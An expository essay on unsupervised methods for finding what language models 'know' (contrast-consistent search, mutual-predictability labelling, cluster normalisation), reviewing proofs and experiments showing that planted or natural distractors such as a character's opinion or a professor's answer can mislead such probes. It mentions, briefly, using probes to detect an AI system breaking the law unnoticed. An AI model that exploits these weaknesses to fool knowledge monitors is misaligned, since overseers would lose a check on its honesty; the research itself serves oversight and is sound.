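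When 2n − 2 ≤ d, a linear probe can fit every non-constant labelling with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. It cannot fit a constant labelling. Answering "Yes" to everything would require θ·x⁺ + b to be positive and θ·x⁻ + b to be negative for every pair, but subtracting the means makes both quantities average to b, which cannot be both positive and negative. Mean subtraction therefore rules out the probe that only detects the word "Yes", along with its mirror image, but in general position it rules out nothing else.

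Burns and colleagues had 300 training pairs for COPA, their smallest dataset, with one wording per question. For n = 300, 2n − 2 = 598, which is within the limit if the activations have 1,024 entries. A linear probe can then fit all 2³⁰⁰ − 2 non-constant labellings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At this width the guarantee holds for up to 513 pairs, and with the 5,120 entries of LLaMA-2-13B it holds for up to 2,561. Beyond the limit, a linear probe may still fit many labellings, though not necessarily all of them.

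This result covers only the training questions. If someone labels the 300 questions by tossing a coin, some probe will reproduce those labels, but the labels have no pattern that would extend to new questions. The probe's outputs on new pairs need not be confident or opposite, so measuring its loss on held-out questions would expose the problem. The derivation therefore doesn't explain away the accuracy of CCS on test questions. It does show that a low training loss is very weak evidence that a probe has found anything. A probe for a feature the model does represent linearly, such as common belief, could have a low loss on new questions too.

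Pooling several wordings of each question can also break the condition. Burns and colleagues used about nine wordings per dataset and subtracted the means separately for each, which creates two linear relations per wording. With 300 questions, nine wordings make 2,700 pairs, so the vectors would need 2 × 2,700 − 2 × 9 = 5,382 dimensions to have no other linear relations, far more than the 1,024 available. A probe would then have to fit a pattern that holds across wordings, which is less likely to happen by chance.

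How much harder depends on how rewording changes the activations. If rewording only shifted all of them by the same amount, subtracting the means would cancel the shift and the nine sets would be identical. They would still span just 598 dimensions, and any non-constant labelling of the questions would fit as before. Real activations presumably fall between these extremes.

### Would more logic help?

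The only logical relation CCS uses is between a claim and its denial. Burns and colleagues suggest adding further consistency constraints, which would exclude some features. For example, a conjunction is true only if both of its parts are. The cat feature assigns 1 to "Cats are mammals" and 0 to "Paris is in France", so it should assign 0 to their conjunction. But it assigns 1, because the conjunction mentions cats. Requiring paraphrases to receive the same value would similarly exclude a feature that depended on a question's first word.

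Rivals to truth such as common belief are different. Let B be "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" and M be "People have walked on the Moon". Neither sentence implies anything about the other, so all four ways of assigning them truth values are consistent.

| Sentence | Truth | Common belief | A person who rejects both | A person who accepts only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
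| M | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Not B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B and M | No | Yes | No | No |
| B or M | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not both B and M | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Every column satisfies every law of propositional logic, because once B and M have values, the ordinary rules for "not", "and" and "or" fix the value of every sentence built from them. More generally, if k sentences are logically independent, each of the 2ᵏ ways of assigning them truth values extends to a coherent set of verdicts on all their combinations. For 20 such sentences there are 1,048,576 coherent sets, only one of which is entirely correct.

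A test based only on logical laws can therefore exclude incoherent features but cannot choose among coherent ones. Even more assignments pass if probabilities are allowed in place of true and false, because every weighted average of coherent assignments obeys the laws of probability.

Entailment between sentences reduces the number of candidates. "Fido is a poodle" entails "Fido is a dog", which rules out one of the four ways to assign true and false to the two sentences. The other three all describe ways the world could be, and logic doesn't determine what breed Fido is, or whether he is a dog. Mathematics is a partial exception. "Two is larger than nine" contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, so a test that included those axioms would exclude any feature that classified it as true. But someone would have to supply the axioms, which would then act as a few very powerful labels.

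Stricter tests could also exclude the model's own view. Checking a large set of beliefs for consistency takes a lot of computation, so that view might contain contradictions, and a test that demanded perfect coherence would then reject it along with its rivals. A milder test could rank the candidates by coherence, assuming that a capable model's own view is more coherent than its picture of someone else's. That assumption is a guess about how models work, and the laws of logic do not support it.

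### Few features, or few that matter?

These results are compatible with Burns's hypotheses, which require only that a model represent few coherent sets of verdicts, not that truth be the only one. For 20 independent sentences, logic alone allows 1,048,576 assignments, which leaves 20 bits of information missing. Most of those assignments are of no use to a model, and Burns expected only one to three bits to be missing.

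Farquhar and colleagues argue instead that many assignments would be useful to a model. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions helps a model predict text from the internet. They also point out that language models can represent a great many features at once. All of these belief systems would be roughly coherent, so adding logical tests would not rule them out.

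The theorems support neither side's prediction about models. Farquhar and colleagues have the more specific argument, because they name features that would reduce a model's prediction error. But a belief system can be useful in some contexts without being active in all of them, and Burns's first hypothesis covered only features that a model represents *consistently*.

Neither side's argument addresses another problem with counting features, which is that a model with few features could still have an enormous number of directions that pass the consistency test. Suppose a model stores each of d unrelated facts along its own axis, with the activation at +1 for a true statement of the fact and −1 for a false one. The model has only d features, but a probe can combine them with any choice of signs. Each of the 2ᵈ combinations confidently gives every statement and its negation opposite labels,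 although only the combination with all signs positive matches the truth.

Real models don't seem this fragmented, since the CCS probe trained on Amazon reviews also worked on other subjects. Still, Burns's plan works only if the list of features is short and the model applies each feature in the same way across subjects.

### A similar result about images

Researchers who study images had already run into the same kind of problem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that try to learn, without labels, a representation with a separate coordinate for each factor behind the data, such as an object's position or colour in an image. They proved that no such method can work for arbitrary data.

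The idea is easiest to see with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, which both follow a standard normal distribution. Define two new quantities:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables w₁ and w₂ are also independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Drawing w₁ and w₂, converting them back to z₁ and z₂, and then making an image produces exactly the same distribution of images as the original process. Unlabelled images therefore contain no evidence about which pair is the real factors, even though a representation that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes w₁ with w₂. The theorem extends this result to two or more independent factors with any distributions that have densities, and shows that there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors.

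Farquhar and colleagues describe their result as analogous to the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. In both cases, a rival solution satisfies the training objective as well as the intended one does. But the theorem is considerably stronger, because its alternative solutions produce identical data, so no method that uses only the data can tell them apart. The rival probes match truth on one particular loss, and a different unsupervised test might separate them from truth, as the rule for conjunctions does with the cat feature. The argument from coherent assignments comes closer to the theorem, because it applies to every logical test.

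Neither result makes success impossible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure in real data, and that a method might naturally settle on the right solution. Locatello and colleagues make the same point, and say that assumptions about both the method and the data are necessary. They mention a classical case with suitable assumptions, in which a recording is a linear mixture of independent signals that are not normally distributed. The mixture then determines the signals, apart from their order and scale.

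They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. CCS may have the same problem, since Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest unsupervised loss out of ten.

For truth, some of the missing information could come from labels on questions that people can answer. Such labels would quickly eliminate the cat feature, but they would not eliminate common belief if it were correct on every labelled question, such as whether Paris is in France. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried combining unsupervised methods with training on easier tasks, and combining several predictors. These approaches sometimes did better than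 existing ones, but no technique reliably did well on all three challenges, which they had designed to be realistic.

### What decides which probe CCS finds

If many probes have the same loss, which one CCS finds depends on the activations and the training procedure. Burns and colleagues unintentionally provided good evidence of this by training CCS on very small samples with a single wording. It often did well with few pairs, and sometimes with only one, though results varied widely between datasets. Sixty-four pairs span at most 128 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit practically any labelling of them if the model's activations are wider than that and the pairs are in general position. The loss therefore cannot explain why CCS found the accurate labelling, and the explanation must lie in the activations and the training procedure. Burns and colleagues took the result as a sign that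 truth is salient, which is reasonable for the datasets they used.

A short calculation, which is also not from either paper, suggests how salience comes in. Early in training, if the weights are small and b is 0, every verdict is close to 0.5. The logistic function is then nearly a straight line, σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4. Putting this into the original loss and averaging over all pairs gives

L ≈ ¼ − ⅛ × (average of |θ·(x⁺ − x⁻)|)

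plus terms that are much smaller while θ is small. The consistency loss appears only among those smaller terms. So for a given length of θ, the loss at first falls most along the direction where the two halves of a pair are furthest apart on average. That is a measure of salience, and it makes no reference to truth or even to consistency.

The approximation breaks down as the weights grow, and the consistency loss can then change the direction. But the approximation fits Emmons's observation that the direction of greatest variance in the differences performs nearly as well as CCS, and Schouten and Bloem's finding that CCS relies mostly on the confidence loss.

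Farquhar and colleagues list the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model among the things that could determine which probe CCS learns. They know of no robust argument that any of these leads to truth. The most prominent feature might be the model's knowledge, what remains of the difference between "Yes" and "No", or something else. If CCS picks the most prominent feature, adding a sufficiently prominent but irrelevant feature to the text should make CCS find that one instead, even when the activations still represent the right answer.

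## Experiments that add a competing feature to the text

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant feature can mislead CCS. They randomly split the questions into two halves and altered the texts in each half differently. A probe that tracks the alteration should get only about 50 per cent of the questions right but predict almost perfectly which half each question belongs to.

The researchers used three datasets from the original CCS experiments: film reviews (IMDb), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and topic classification (DBpedia). The models were Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters; T5-11B; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They tested CCS, the principal-component method and k-means, which sorts the differences between the two halves of each pair into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random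 starting points and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

### Banana and Shed

In the simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ended half of the texts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Before this change, all three unsupervised methods classified sentiment well from Chinchilla's activations on the film reviews. Afterwards, their accuracy was 50 per cent. The principal-component method and k-means now separated "Banana" texts from "Shed" texts. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their starting points, predicted the random word perfectly, but others did not. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss would not reliably select one for sentiment, because a probe for either feature can in principle reach zero loss.

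The activations still represented the sentiment of the reviews. In a plot of their top three principal components, positive and negative reviews formed separate groups, though less clearly than the two words did. A supervised probe also scored well, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on its training data, which can be high even for labels with no pattern. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, because they repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, and tested the probes on held-out reviews. Logistic regression scored 94 per cent and CCS scored 53 per cent.

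On DBpedia, the right answer remained the most prominent feature of Chinchilla's activations despite the added word, and the principal-component method and k-means still found it. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than Chinchilla, although some CCS probes trained on T5-FLAN-XXL also learned the word. On T5-11B, the results for reviews and passages resembled Chinchilla's, with lower accuracy overall, but all the unsupervised methods were near chance on DBpedia.

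The word can affect the result even though it is the same in both halves of a contrast pair and CCS looks for differences between them. Suppose the label "positive" or "negative" moves the final activation by +3 or −3 along some direction when the text ends in "Banana", but only by +1 or −1 when it ends in "Shed". The "positive" texts then average 2 and the "negative" texts average −2. Subtracting these means leaves every "Banana" pair at 1 and −1, and every "Shed" pair at −1 and 1. Truth produced the same positions in the earlier example of the mammals and reptiles.

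Laurito and colleagues describe how a feature shared by both halves of a contrast pair can still affect the difference between their activations. This can happen if the model represents some combination of that feature and the label, even if the combination is not useful to the model. In the example, the combination arises because one word changes how strongly the label affects the activation. Restricting CCS to linear probes therefore does not reliably exclude absurd features.

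### Alice's opinion

Random words rarely divide real datasets, so Farquhar and colleagues next tested a more natural feature, a character's opinion. They introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and inserted at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The text then ended with a speaker giving their own view of the review. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. CCS did this more consistently than in the experiment with random words. The other layers of Chinchilla gave the same result.

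The probes followed Alice's opinion after a single mention in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL, for which Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of mentions from zero to seven. They suspect that training to follow instructions made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting something simpler than Alice's beliefs, namely whether two words match. Alice's opinion and the speaker's answer are each either "positive" or "negative", so a probe for whether the words are the same would give identical results. The probes could also be tracking which answer fits the text, because the prompt includes the sentence "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers", which makes Alice's opinion a likely next word when the speaker answers.

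Their next experiment avoids the matching words. In the topic-classification task, the prompt contained three worked examples. Alice classified an album correctly but misclassified two companies, and the prompt explained that she is an anti-capitalist and avoids the word "company". The prompt did not include her answer to the final question. Half of the test questions were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, while still classifying other topics well. The principal-component method and k-means classified companies correctly too.

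This is better evidence that CCS can pick up a character's point of view, but a probe that perfectly tracked the truth of the completed sentence would also appear to have been misled by Alice. The text that the model processed ended with "Alice says" and a choice. If Alice avoids the right answer when the topic is a company, the wrong choice makes that sentence true.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes followed Alice on the company questions, and the principal-component method answered all of them correctly. However, the accuracy of Mistral-7B's own outputs on these questions fell from 96 to 39 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97 to 17. This comes close to the case that motivated CCS, but it is not a clean example of imitation, because Mistral-7B's accuracy on the other topics also fell, from 98 to 62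 per cent. Laurito and colleagues think that Alice's implied opinion may be less prominent in small models than in Chinchilla.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also compared three plausible prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt presented a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were more accurate with the literal and professor prompts than with the default, especially the principal-component method and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt.

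Farquhar and colleagues argue that irrelevant details of the prompt should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. An instruction to avoid myths is not entirely irrelevant to a dataset of myths, though. Laurito and colleagues considered many of the TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and when they used this dataset their results varied too much to support a conclusion. They also ran the three prompts on CommonClaim, another dataset with many common misconceptions, and obtained these accuracies on Mistral-7B:

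| Method | Default (%) | Literal (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Principal-component method | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

They conclude that the knowledge feature itself has different qualities under different prompts. A simpler explanation, suggested by the first row, is that the instructions made the information more salient, and so easier to find without labels. A probe trained with labels did equally well under all three prompts, so the activations probably contained about the same information each time. The effect of the prompt would still be a practical problem, because someone without labels could not measure which prompt worked best.

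### Removing the distractor by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair called cluster normalisation. It divides the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations and subtracts each group's own "positive" and "negative" means, instead of those of the whole dataset. It also rescales the activations in each group to the same variance.

In the invented example, the "Banana" pairs would form one group and the "Shed" pairs another. Within the "Banana" group, the texts labelled "positive" are all at 3 and those labelled "negative" are all at −3, so subtracting each label's mean leaves zero. The same happens in the "Shed" group, so the distractor disappears. If truth also moved each text up or down by 1, that difference would remain.

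The groups must not depend on which answer is right, or the subtraction would remove truth as well. Laurito and colleagues therefore cluster the average of the two activations in each pair. One half of the pair is true and the other false, so the effect of truth cancels in the average, whereas the effect of a word that appears in both halves does not. On Mistral-7B they found these accuracies on the film reviews:

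| Method | Random words, usual means (%) | Random words, cluster means (%) | Alice, usual means (%) | Alice, cluster means (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-component method | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |

Logistic regression scored 94 per cent with the random words and 85 per cent with Alice's opinion. The repair therefore recovered much of the lost accuracy, except for the principal-component method in the Alice experiment. It usually helped on the other five models too, though it made CCS worse on Phi-2 when Alice's opinion was in the text. Her opinion also distracted the probes less than in the original experiment. Most CCS probes on Mistral-7B scored near chance on sentiment with the usual means, but according to Laurito and colleagues, her opinion influenced only a few of them.

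The method depends on the averages containing no information about the right answer, and Laurito and colleagues say this needs more investigation. A model may well represent that a review is positive before it reaches the label. That information would be in both halves and would not cancel. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every "positive" text in the cluster of positive reviews would be true, and subtracting the cluster's mean would remove the effect of truth.

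For the same reason, clustering cannot distinguish truth from a competing feature such as common belief. Both may be represented in the question before the label, and both reverse when the label changes. Cluster normalisation removes whichever feature the averages cluster by, and leaves both if they cluster by neither. Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

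### Labels that predict one another

Farquhar and colleagues expected future unsupervised methods to fail in similar ways, partly because CCS and the principal-component method already gave similar answers despite having different motivations. A more recent method tests this prediction better because it uses the model's outputs instead of a probe.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the newer method that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compared with CCS, searches for a set of "True" and "False" labels that make sense together. It measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing all the other examples with their labels. This quantity, called mutual predictability, is

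P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being labelled "True", and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM typically starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly selects an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new set if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the new set, which helps it escape a poor start, but does so less often as the search goes on.

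Researchers can then fine-tune the model on these labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on TruthfulQA, this gave accuracy 1.1 percentage points lower than training on correct labels. Because the labels are the words "True" and "False", the model's understanding of those words can also help determine which group gets which label, whereas the sign of a CCS probe is arbitrary.

The paper demonstrates a limit of ICM with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the task description revealed this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. No unsupervised method could be expected to guess it, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when the right concept is available but another is more prominent.

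*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* proposes mutual predictability because many prominent features can satisfy logical consistency, but it is unclear why mutual predictability should favour truth over another prominent feature. Suppose each of 100 mathematics problems comes with a professor's opinion, which is right only half the time. If the labels follow the professor, the model might give each one a probability of 0.99 after seeing the others. If the labels are correct, the probability might be only 0.8, because checking the mathematics is harder. The professor's labels then score 100 × ln 0.99 ≈ −1, while the correct ones score 100 × ln 0.8 ≈ −22. Both sets can be logically consistent, so the professor's labels would get the better overall score.

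### A professor's answer and other cues

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this imagined one in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to each GSM8K problem, one correct and one incorrect, followed by the claim that the first was more correct than the second. In one version, the prompt also included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In another, a randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation, and in a third, a randomly chosen solution was in the past or future tense.

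They tested CCS, the principal-component method and two newer approaches. Bootstrapped prompting has the model label some examples, puts those labels into the next prompt as if they were correct, and repeats. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues had examined simpler alternatives to ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, and describe bootstrapping as similar to ICM in accuracy while using much less compute. The easy-to-hard approach trains a probe on labels from an easy task, here comparing two numbers, in the hope that it will also work on a harder one.

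The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation cue, and within 2 points with the tense cue. Accuracy fell even though Canavan and colleagues had made two choices that favour the unsupervised methods. They used labels to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe, and they read the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified problems.

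A probe that only detected matching words could not track the professor's answer, because the professor gives a number while the answer to the claim is "True" or "False". The probe must therefore depend on which solution contains that number, which makes this experiment more informative than the one with Alice's stated opinion. But a professor's answer is normally good evidence about a mathematics problem, so the model may have changed its own assessment in response. A less accurate probe could then still be measuring that assessment correctly.

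Canavan and colleagues think the three cues had different effects because they differ in salience. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the same loss of accuracy it is supposed to explain. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the activations directly and found that the most prominent grouping usually matched the feature the probes learned. This is true almost by definition for the principal-component method, but it is a real prediction for CCS. Runs of CCS on the same activations sometimes learned different features, so prominence doesn't fully predict which feature CCS learns.

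Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on the mathematics problems that include the professor's answer, but it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. They do not explain why. One possible reason is that these problems differ in many ways, so their activations may not cluster by which solution the professor supports. The words "Banana" and "Shed" split the texts into groups much more clearly.

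### Competing features already in the data

Two of Canavan and colleagues' datasets already contained a competing feature, so they needed no added cue. One of them, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except ensembles of principal-component probes.

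The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. So naming the intended feature in the question doesn't always direct a probe to it.

The easy-to-hard probe learned its direction from number comparisons and never trained on the unlabelled texts, yet its answers on LIAR still matched political leaning better than fact. Salience in those texts therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps political leaning affects whether Llama represents a statement as true. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether many politicians' claims are correct, leaving little factual knowledge for any probe to find.

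Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve on this. One trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. The labels for the easy comparisons are meant to exclude irrelevant features, while the CCS loss keeps the probe suited to the harder task.

The other combines 128 or 256 probes, taken either from random directions or from the leading principal components. Even if the most prominent component is a distractor, another might represent truth. One version goes through the probes in turn and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This could easily strengthen a distractor that many of the probes share. Another version gives more weight to probes that do well on the number comparisons. Each weight is proportional to

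e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. If there were 256 components and only one did better than chance, it would still receive only about 18 per cent of the total weight.

Ensembles of principal-component probes succeeded on LIAR but did not avoid the competing feature on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or methods that fine-tune the model, so these could be more robust.

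### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

Canavan and colleagues also removed two other convenient properties of the usual test datasets. The first is the balance between correct and wrong solutions. If every solution in the training set is wrong, subtracting the means should remove the effect of truth. Surprisingly, CCS and the principal-component method did as well or better on GSM8K with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set. With only correct solutions, they did significantly worse. Subtracting the means should cause a problem in both cases, so this argument doesn't fully explain how these activations behave.

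A more realistic task was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC above 0.75, at 0.87. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to salient features such as answer length.

The other convenience is that the questions have answers. To remove it, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect, and used Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. They measured this by the share of the variance in all the scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

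relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

Here G is the set of mathematics scores, and X is an equal mixture of G and the opinion scores. If the mathematics and opinion scores have the same distribution, the result is 50 per cent. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 per cent. If the two sets of scores have the same average, a result below 60 per cent means the mathematics scores were less than about 1.2 times as spread out as the opinion scores.

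The low values had different causes. CCS separated the mathematics from the politics, which doesn't require judging whether anything is true. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the liberal opinions as correct. Both results count against Burns's idea that confidence could help identify the model's own view, because a method can assign high confidence to claims that have no correct answer.

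### How often would this happen without a planted feature?

None of these experiments estimates how often unsupervised probes find the wrong feature in practice. Farquhar and colleagues designed their distractors so that probes would learn them, and Canavan and colleagues chose features already known to cause problems for language models. The datasets on which CCS first did well were also not a random sample of possible uses.

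Planted features also compete more strongly with truth than most natural ones do, because they divide the texts evenly. In the invented example, the variance due to the word is 1 when "Banana" appears in half of the texts. If it appeared in only a tenth, the variance would fall to 0.36, and truth would more easily be the stronger feature. A natural distractor present in only a few texts would need a much larger effect on each to mislead a probe.

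On the other hand, a planted feature is unusually easy to detect. It is unrelated to the right answer, so a probe that learns it scores about 50 per cent. A probe for a natural feature that agreed with the right answer on 80 per cent of the questions would look like a slightly noisy truth probe. Nobody could design a test to expose it without first identifying the feature. Canavan and colleagues worry most about uses where nobody can check a probe's answers, such as detecting that an AI system has broken the law in a way that people would not notice.

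## How many directions classify equally well

Burns hoped that researchers could list a model's truth-like features by repeatedly searching for one that does not correlate with those already found. Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried a similar search and was still finding accurate directions after 20 rounds. But he required each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which is different from requiring their answers to be uncorrelated.

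He used two of the models from the original CCS experiments, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and kept only the datasets on which a supervised linear probe was at least 90 per cent accurate. This restricts the study to questions the models can answer. It also selects the cases where true and false texts are easiest to separate, which makes it likely that many directions will classify well.

### Probes with no training

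Roger found that untrained probes, with directions drawn at random, averaged about 75 per cent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Like Burns and colleagues, he used the test labels to choose each probe's sign, but this would raise the accuracy of pure guessing by only about 2 points.

A short calculation, which is not in his post, suggests what 75 per cent means. A probe's answer depends on the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair. Let T be the variance of these differences due to truth and R the variance due to everything else. If everything else varies along many directions and is roughly normally distributed, the average accuracy of a random direction with the better sign is

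½ + (1/π) arctan √(T/R)

This is 75 per cent when T = R, which is when truth accounts for half the variance in the differences. A random direction then has a good chance of picking up enough of the truth-related variance to be useful.

In the comments on the post, Burns also took the random probes as evidence that accurate directions can be very salient, though he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. The 64 per cent that Fry and colleagues found for random directions is consistent with his doubt. Roger had written that CCS beats random probes, but not by a huge margin. Burns objected that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent removes four-fifths of the errors, but he agreed that future work should compare CCS with random probes instead of with 50 per cent.

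### Twenty perpendicular directions

In the main experiment, which follows an idea of Nora Belrose's, Roger ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where the first direction scored 92 per cent and the second 91.

A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so CCS had found something the datasets share rather than a separate quirk in each.

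Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs. He said combinations of them are often good candidates too, but he had tested this only with older code and did not include the results. Deciding which of the 20 to combine takes 20 bits of information, whereas Burns had expected only one to three bits to be missing.

Burns answered that he had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He cared about how many of the directions classify texts differently as true or false. He guessed that the result arose because the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, where many planes fit between them. If so, the 20 vectors are equivalent directions, and someone who only wants answers doesn't need any of the 20 bits.

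Starting CCS from different random points gave fairly similar directions, at least on datasets where the probes were very accurate. Roger notes that even a cosine similarity of 0.4 is large in spaces with this many dimensions. Two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03. But 0.4 still means an angle of 66 degrees, so directions that count as similar can be far from identical.

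### One signal in many coordinates

Roger described perpendicular probes as using completely different information. Alex Mennen, a commenter, gave a simple example in which they use almost the same information. Suppose an activation has n entries, and entry i is

xᵢ = X + εᵢ

where X is one strong signal shared by all the entries and each εᵢ is a little independent noise. A probe that reads only the first entry is perpendicular to one that reads only the second. Yet if X has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.01, the outputs of the two probes have a correlation of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. There are n such probes, all perpendicular to one another and all reading X.

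Removing entries one at a time barely affects how accurately the rest measure X. With 100 entries, the average of all of them measures X with a noise variance of 0.01/100 = 0.0001. After 20 removals, the average of the remaining 80 has a noise variance of 0.000125. A repeated search that picked one entry each time would therefore keep finding directions with little loss of accuracy, as Roger's did. But subtracting the average of all the entries from each one removes X completely in a single step.

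Repeated searches often find many perpendicular directions for properties other than truth too. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed the same kind of search with supervised classifiers to remove information such as gender from a model's representations. They explained that removing one classifier's direction is not enough because several directions can often partly capture the same property. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of this method on the part-of-speech information in BERT, an earlier language model. Although this doesn't show that BERT has 20 different concepts of part of speech, it removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

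Roger's 20 accurate directions could all carry one signal, as in the redundancy example. A model with several rival features could also produce 20 such directions on datasets where those features agree.

### Accurate but inconsistent

Some of the CCS probes also fail the criterion that was supposed to make them truth-like. Roger found that their CCS loss on texts outside the training set was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. They often classified both texts in a pair as true, or both as false.

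Such a probe can still give the right answer. A probe that outputs 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.90 for "No" has a loss of about 1.60, but its averaged answer is 0.545, which counts as "Yes". In Roger's experiments, the probes were usually more confident about the correct half, so their accuracy stayed high. He attributes the high losses to overfitting and recommends more data or stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. Overfitting is plausible for COPA on UnifiedQA, one of the cases he examined, because a linear probe with 1,024 weights can fit practically any labelling of 300 training pairs.

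Burns thought accuracy mattered much more than loss. He saw CCS as a way to cluster a given set of texts, and pointed out that the training set could include the questions people most want answered. However, a user without labels cannot measure accuracy and must rely on the loss.

CCS also became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer when Roger added "That's right!" to the end of each text. Logistic regression did not, so an accurate direction still existed, but CCS no longer found it. Reading the activations eight layers earlier made CCS less sensitive to the added words.

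### Removing the difference of means

Roger then tried removing the difference-of-means direction instead. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, the removal replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (u·x)u

Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50 per cent accuracy. He concluded that a single direction contains all the linearly available information about truth and that CCS does not find it. Burns found the result encouraging and took it as a sign that there is "functionally one truth-like feature". To get a better direction, he suggested sorting texts by their CCS answers and taking the difference between the two groups' means.

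Another commenter suspected that the result was a fact about linear algebra. They created artificial points with two coordinates that were each predictive on their own, removed the difference of means, and found that no linear classifier did well afterwards.

Belrose and colleagues prove the general result. For any label, no linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean. (A loss is convex if, roughly, its graph never bends downwards. The usual loss for logistic regression is an example.)

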